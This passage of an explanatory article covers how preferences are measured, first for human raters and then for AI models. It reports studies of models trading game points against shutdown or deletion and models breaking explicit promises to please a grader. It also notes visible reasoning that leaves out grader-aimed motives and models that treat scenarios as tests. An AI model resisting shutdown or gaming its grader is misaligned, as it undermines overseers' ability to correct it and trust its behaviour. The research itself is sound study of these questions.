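A forced choice also can't show whether either answer is any good. Raters may split evenly between two excellent answers to one prompt and between two terrible answers to another, which gives a reward difference of zero in both cases. Suppose the developer adds a button for "both are bad", and 10% of raters use it for the first pair and 80% for the second. If the Boltzmann model with β = 1 applies to all three responses, the reward for each answer in the first pair is 1.50 higher than for "both are bad", and the reward for each answer in the second pair is 2.08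 lower. To compare the two pairs, the developer has to assume that raters apply the same standard to both prompts.

These extra responses are useful only if the developer keeps them. Suppose two answers each contain a serious error, and 60 of 100 raters notice and mark both as bad. The other 40 miss the errors and prefer the longer answer by 30 to 10. A developer who discards the 60 responses that didn't pick a winner will learn only from the raters who missed the errors. Discarding comparisons that raters skipped carries a similar risk, since raters may have skipped the hardest ones or the ones they understood best.

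Adding a button doesn't guarantee that raters will consider it. If half of them notice it, and 80% of those who do think both answers are bad, only 40% will click it. The developer could instead ask every rater whether each answer is acceptable, and then ask which is better. This takes longer, but it lets a rater who calls S the better answer also say that neither is good enough.

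## When the chooser is an AI system

To find out what a language model prefers, researchers usually show it two options and make it pick one, as developers do with raters. The options are often states of the world, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from deletion.

An AI model's choices might help to predict what it will do when it acts on its own, or show whether training has given it the values its developers intended. Some researchers also think that models may have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, and treat satisfied preferences as a sign of welfare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already takes this possibility into account. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) describes the company's promise to keep the weights of retired models, interview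 each model before retiring it, and publish the answers.

### What "preference" means for a model

Researchers can use the word "preference" without claiming that a model wants things as a person does. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, look for a correlation between what a model says it likes and what it chooses. They leave open whether models have preferences in a more demanding sense, such as one that requires consciousness. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the stronger claim that large models have value systems, on the grounds that a single utility function accounts for most of their choices.

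The opposing view is that the choices reflect the prompt. A language model learns from text by people with very different values, and different prompts may draw on different parts of that text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context.

Consistency alone can't settle this disagreement, because a model that always picked the alphabetically first option would have a perfectly coherent ranking. A more informative test is to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the ranking stays the same.

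### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

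where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. These models also tended to follow the fitted utilities when they answered in their own words. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Such agreement between formats is better evidence of a preference than coherence within one format, although the utilities don't explain many of the answers.

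The most striking results were exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 0.5 for both countries and b differs by 1.15, the rate is exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If another prompt reduced the difference in b to 0.8, the rate would fall to about 5.

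Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of two models barely changed with translation, typing errors, different option labels, rewording or long stretches of unrelated code. But none of these checks gave the models a different task.

### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik and colleagues asked five models the same kind of question while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed position significantly between at least two contexts.

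Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

An analyst who retained every context could still use the unambiguous choice relation, which ranks two options only when the retained choices never conflict. The analyst would first have to replace the noisy individual choices with utilities. The relation would still rank most very good outcomes against very bad ones, but the exchange rates would become ranges, like the price of Norman's football tickets.

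To narrow those ranges, the analyst would need a reason to distrust some of the contexts. The prompt with no task is not an obvious standard, since Trhlik and colleagues found that it often gave unusual results. There is also little sign that the models misunderstood the outcomes when they wrote for Reddit. They may have been choosing what would suit a Reddit post rather than judging which outcome is better. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model thinks the user expects.

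Smaller changes, such as rewording the question, also matter when the options are closely matched. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between names, numbers and invented cities, using 50 similar wordings of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Some tendencies were strong on average, such as choosing the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, but the wording could strengthen or weaken them, often for no obvious reason.

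The Boltzmann model suggests why wording might matter more for baby names than for nuclear war. Suppose a wording adds 0.5 to the reward of one of two options. If the options were equally good before, that option's share rises from 50% to 62%. If the option was already ahead by 3, its share rises only from 95% to 97%.

Some apparent context effects may be changes in the options themselves. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve study, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which one player divides a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits and seemed more averse to inequality than people usually are. When the researchers hid the social context, the models moved toward maximising their own payoff.

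This need not be inconsistent. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, a person who gets less money is part of the option, because they would still get less if someone else made the decision. A prompt that hides the other player may therefore have removed part of what the model was choosing between. In a second task, where models accepted or rejected job offers, Cook and colleagues found the choices harder to reconcile with any stable preference.

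### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

Another method attaches an unwelcome consequence to an option and makes it more severe until the model changes its choice. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to maximise their points in a game. Picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also led to something unwelcome, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time.

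They tested eight models on these six scenarios, with 50 answers at each intensity. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, they classed 5 (10.4%) as showing meaningful coherence and 26 (54.2%) as showing no trade-off. The other 17 showed weak trade-offs.

Claude Opus 4.1 chose consistently in the shutdown scenario, taking the three points at every intensity, so the 54.2% is not evidence of incoherence. It may have put more weight on the stated goal of the game than on avoiding shutdown, or it may not have expected to be shut down. In the deletion scenario, it gave up the third point as soon as the intensity rose above zero.

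The 10.4% is probably too low, because the top two categories required the choices to change in one direction at every step. As the threatened restriction on its capabilities grew, GPT-4o went from nearly always picking 3 to rarely picking it. Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as weak because the rate didn't fall at every step. But even if the true probabilities had followed their fitted curve exactly, chance variation in samples of 50 would have broken the decline at some step more than half the time.

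### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung tested whether models act on the preferences they state. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then put each in a simulated building with four rooms. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions in which every room was free to enter. In another ten, the favourite-topic room cost 20 coins and the criticism room cost 2. In the other ten, the favourite-topic room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20.

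| Average letters read per session (favourite topics / criticism) | Free entry | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

When entry was free, the two newer models did what they had said they would like to do. This is good evidence that the stated preference affects behaviour beyond the question that elicited it.

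The results with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price could have driven visits to the favourite room close to zero, so continued visits suggest a strong preference. But each model started the cost sessions with 200 coins, and visiting every room once cost only 42. After paying once to enter a room, a model could read everything in it. A model that understood the rules therefore had little need to economise. The models were also not told what the coins were for.

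When rooms paid coins, the models earned them by entering, whether or not they read anything. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Its choice of room is therefore better evidence of its preference for coins than of its attitude toward criticism.

### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

Since these studies used different models, outcomes and methods, their disagreements could come from any of the three. Hung held the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, with five repetitions of each of five methods:

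- a forced choice between two outcomes;
- the points game with intensities in numbers;
- the points game with intensities in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another;
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose.

Suppose one model dislikes shutdown more than another does, whichever way Hung asks. This is a stable difference between the models. If the difference appears in forced choices but reverses in the points game, it depends on the method. Hung estimated a variance of 0.0279 for the stable differences and 0.1963 for those that changed with the method, which gives

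0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 87.6%.

In simulated data where the method made no difference, this share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

The 87.6% figure covers only differences between models. If every model preferred interesting work to repetitive work under every method, that shared preference would not add to either variance. Some of the disagreement between methods may also be reasonable, since a model can rank shutdown last among the outcomes and still accept it in a game where it is instructed to maximise points.

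The results also show why repeating a question is a poor substitute for asking a different one. With n methods and k repetitions of each, the reliability of a model's ranking is

0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(nk)).

With five methods and five repetitions, this is 0.35. Unlimited repetitions of the same five methods would raise it only to about 0.42. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods with five repetitions each.

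Similar methods gave similar answers. Across the 15 outcomes, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with predictions of those choices, and the two points games correlated at 0.86 with each other. But the correlation between forced choices and the points game with numbers was only 0.01.

Only the models' attitudes to human oversight met the 0.80 standard. Hung found no stable difference between models in their attitudes to deleting weights, losing memory or leaving a distressing conversation. This is awkward for Anthropic, whose commitments concern similar matters, but it doesn't mean the models are indifferent to these outcomes.

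The main calculation includes only five of the eight models, because the other three gave too few usable answers. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 18% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates.

### Models that always answer B

One reason to flag a model's choice is that it depends on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models picked the same letter even when the options were swapped. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice, and they average over both orders so that such a pair counts as a tie.

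They have some evidence for this. When GPT-4o was offered a car or $3,000, it answered A in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Its choices therefore depended on the options, and it may have valued $3,000 about as much as the car.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that the same pattern can have another cause. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas and counted the dilemmas on which each model mostly chose the same letter in both orders of the options. Claude Opus 4.8 did this on 61% of dilemmas through a subscription client that returned only a letter, but on 22% when it could reason first. For a DeepSeek model, the share fell from 100% to 22%. A model answering at random would do this on about 34% of dilemmas.

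When the models could reason, they took sides on many dilemmas where they had seemed neutral. Won and colleagues compare the earlier behaviour to that of a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. They claim only that the earlier results didn't measure values at all, not that reasoning reveals a model's true values.

In the Boltzmann model, a 50–50 split can mean either equal rewards or a β of zero. A researcher can tell these apart by improving one option, as with the car and the money. An AI system that was indifferent should switch to the better option, while one that ignores the options will keep giving the same letter.

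When a model always picks the same letter, this is a characterization failure, meaning a misunderstanding of the options given the information available, only if the model failed to take in what the letters stood for. Asking it to restate the options would help to show whether it did. If it can restate them and still always answers B, it has understood them, but its choices are still poor evidence of what it prefers.

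Letting the model say it is indifferent would also help, as a tie button does with raters. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model had this option. In the paper's surveys of values, reversing the order of the scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

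### Models that misread the scenario

The clearest cases of characterization failure come from the four-room building. Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as though it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, even though the prompt stated its balance. If it avoided its favourite room for this reason, that choice should not count against its stated preference.

Sonnet 4 paid to enter a room, then failed to realise that it could keep reading without paying again. Both models had the information they needed to realise this. However, the total number of letters dropped out of the prompt as a session went on. A model that stopped early because it thought it had read everything was therefore partly ignorant, which is not the same as being mistaken on Bernheim's definition.

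Both words and numbers can mislead a model. Mikaelson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

Researchers can easily test for these failures by asking questions with known answers, such as how many coins the model has left or which of two pains is worse, and flagging the choice if the answer is wrong. It also helps to ask about the model's beliefs separately from its choices. If a model takes three points despite a threat of shutdown, asking it how likely the shutdown is would show whether it accepts that outcome or doesn't expect it.

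### Models that think they are being tested

A model that expects no shutdown may be right. The threats in the points game were part of a prompt, and a model that ignored them may have understood its situation correctly. If so, Bernheim's definition gives no reason to call its choice a mistake.

The researcher, rather than the model, may have misunderstood the options. If the model thinks it is deciding which digit to print, its choice is poor evidence of its preferences about shutdown, just as buying the only packet of peanuts a shopper noticed is poor evidence of the shopper's preferences about packaging. Researchers should set the choice aside when inferring the model's preferences about shutdown, but it may still be good evidence of how the model behaves in tests.

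Treating the consequences as fictional would be a characterization failure if they were real and the model had enough information to know this.

### Choices aimed at a grader

Models trained by reinforcement learning earn rewards from a grader, usually an automatic process that scores their outputs. A model may learn to do what it thinks the grader will reward, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

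To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

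| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Because the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from, this is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the later version's choices. On coding style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by task. These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3.

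Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model picked the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Breaking the promise in order to please the grader was not a characterization failure, because the model's choice was consistent with the information the researchers had given it, even though they had planted a false belief. If the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake, its developers could object to that goal, but they could not point to a fact the model had misunderstood. The case would be different if a model had good evidence that no grader was present and acted to please one anyway.

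Whether to delete a choice that may reflect a preference for pleasing the grader depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how the model values honesty when nothing else is at stake should set the choice aside. A researcher checking alignment should keep it, because the check is meant to find such preferences.

### How independent the other evidence is

When people choose, a quiz or an eye-tracker can provide evidence beyond the choice itself. But a model's choices, self-reports and visible reasoning all come from the same network, and the training that shaped one may have shaped the others.

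Self-reports about feelings and wishes are the most vulnerable to this problem. Tagliabue and Dung wanted to give models a questionnaire about psychological wellbeing, but most commercial models refused up to 80–100% of their test prompts. Tagliabue and Dung attribute the refusals to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. A model trained to either deny or claim feelings would do so whether or not it had any.

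The models that answered were consistent within each version of the prompt but not between versions. On a scale from 42 to 294, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 210 normally and 253 when it also had to rate an unrelated dialogue for publication. Published answers from interviews with models before retirement may therefore depend on details of the interview that nobody thought important. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview as early evidence that a model's choices change with who asks and how.

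Agreement between a self-report and a choice is convincing only if the two could easily have differed. The 0.99 correlation in Hung's study is weak support, since predicting a choice and making it are nearly the same task. The letters in the four rooms are a better check because the model had to act on its stated interests in a different setting. Factual questions, such as how many coins the model has, are better still for finding misunderstandings, because training may affect the model's answers but can't change the correct ones.

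The visible reasoning a model writes before it answers can show that it misread a balance or suspected the scenario was a test, but it can also leave out what drove the choice. In one set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Reasoning that mentions a grader is therefore a good reason to flag a choice, but not mentioning one is only weak evidence that the choice is reliable.

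Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, might seem like more independent evidence because they aren't part of the model's output. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an outcome's utility from these numbers. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the ranking exists in the network and isn't just a product of curve fitting.

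But the researchers trained the probes on the same choices. If a model had always chosen whatever it predicted a grader would prefer, the probe would have learned to predict those choices, and its success would be no reason to trust them. A probe for a specific misunderstanding would be more useful. Researchers could train one on cases where they know whether the model has registered a price or an error, then apply it while the model makes other choices. They would still have to assume that the same activations mean the same thing in both settings.
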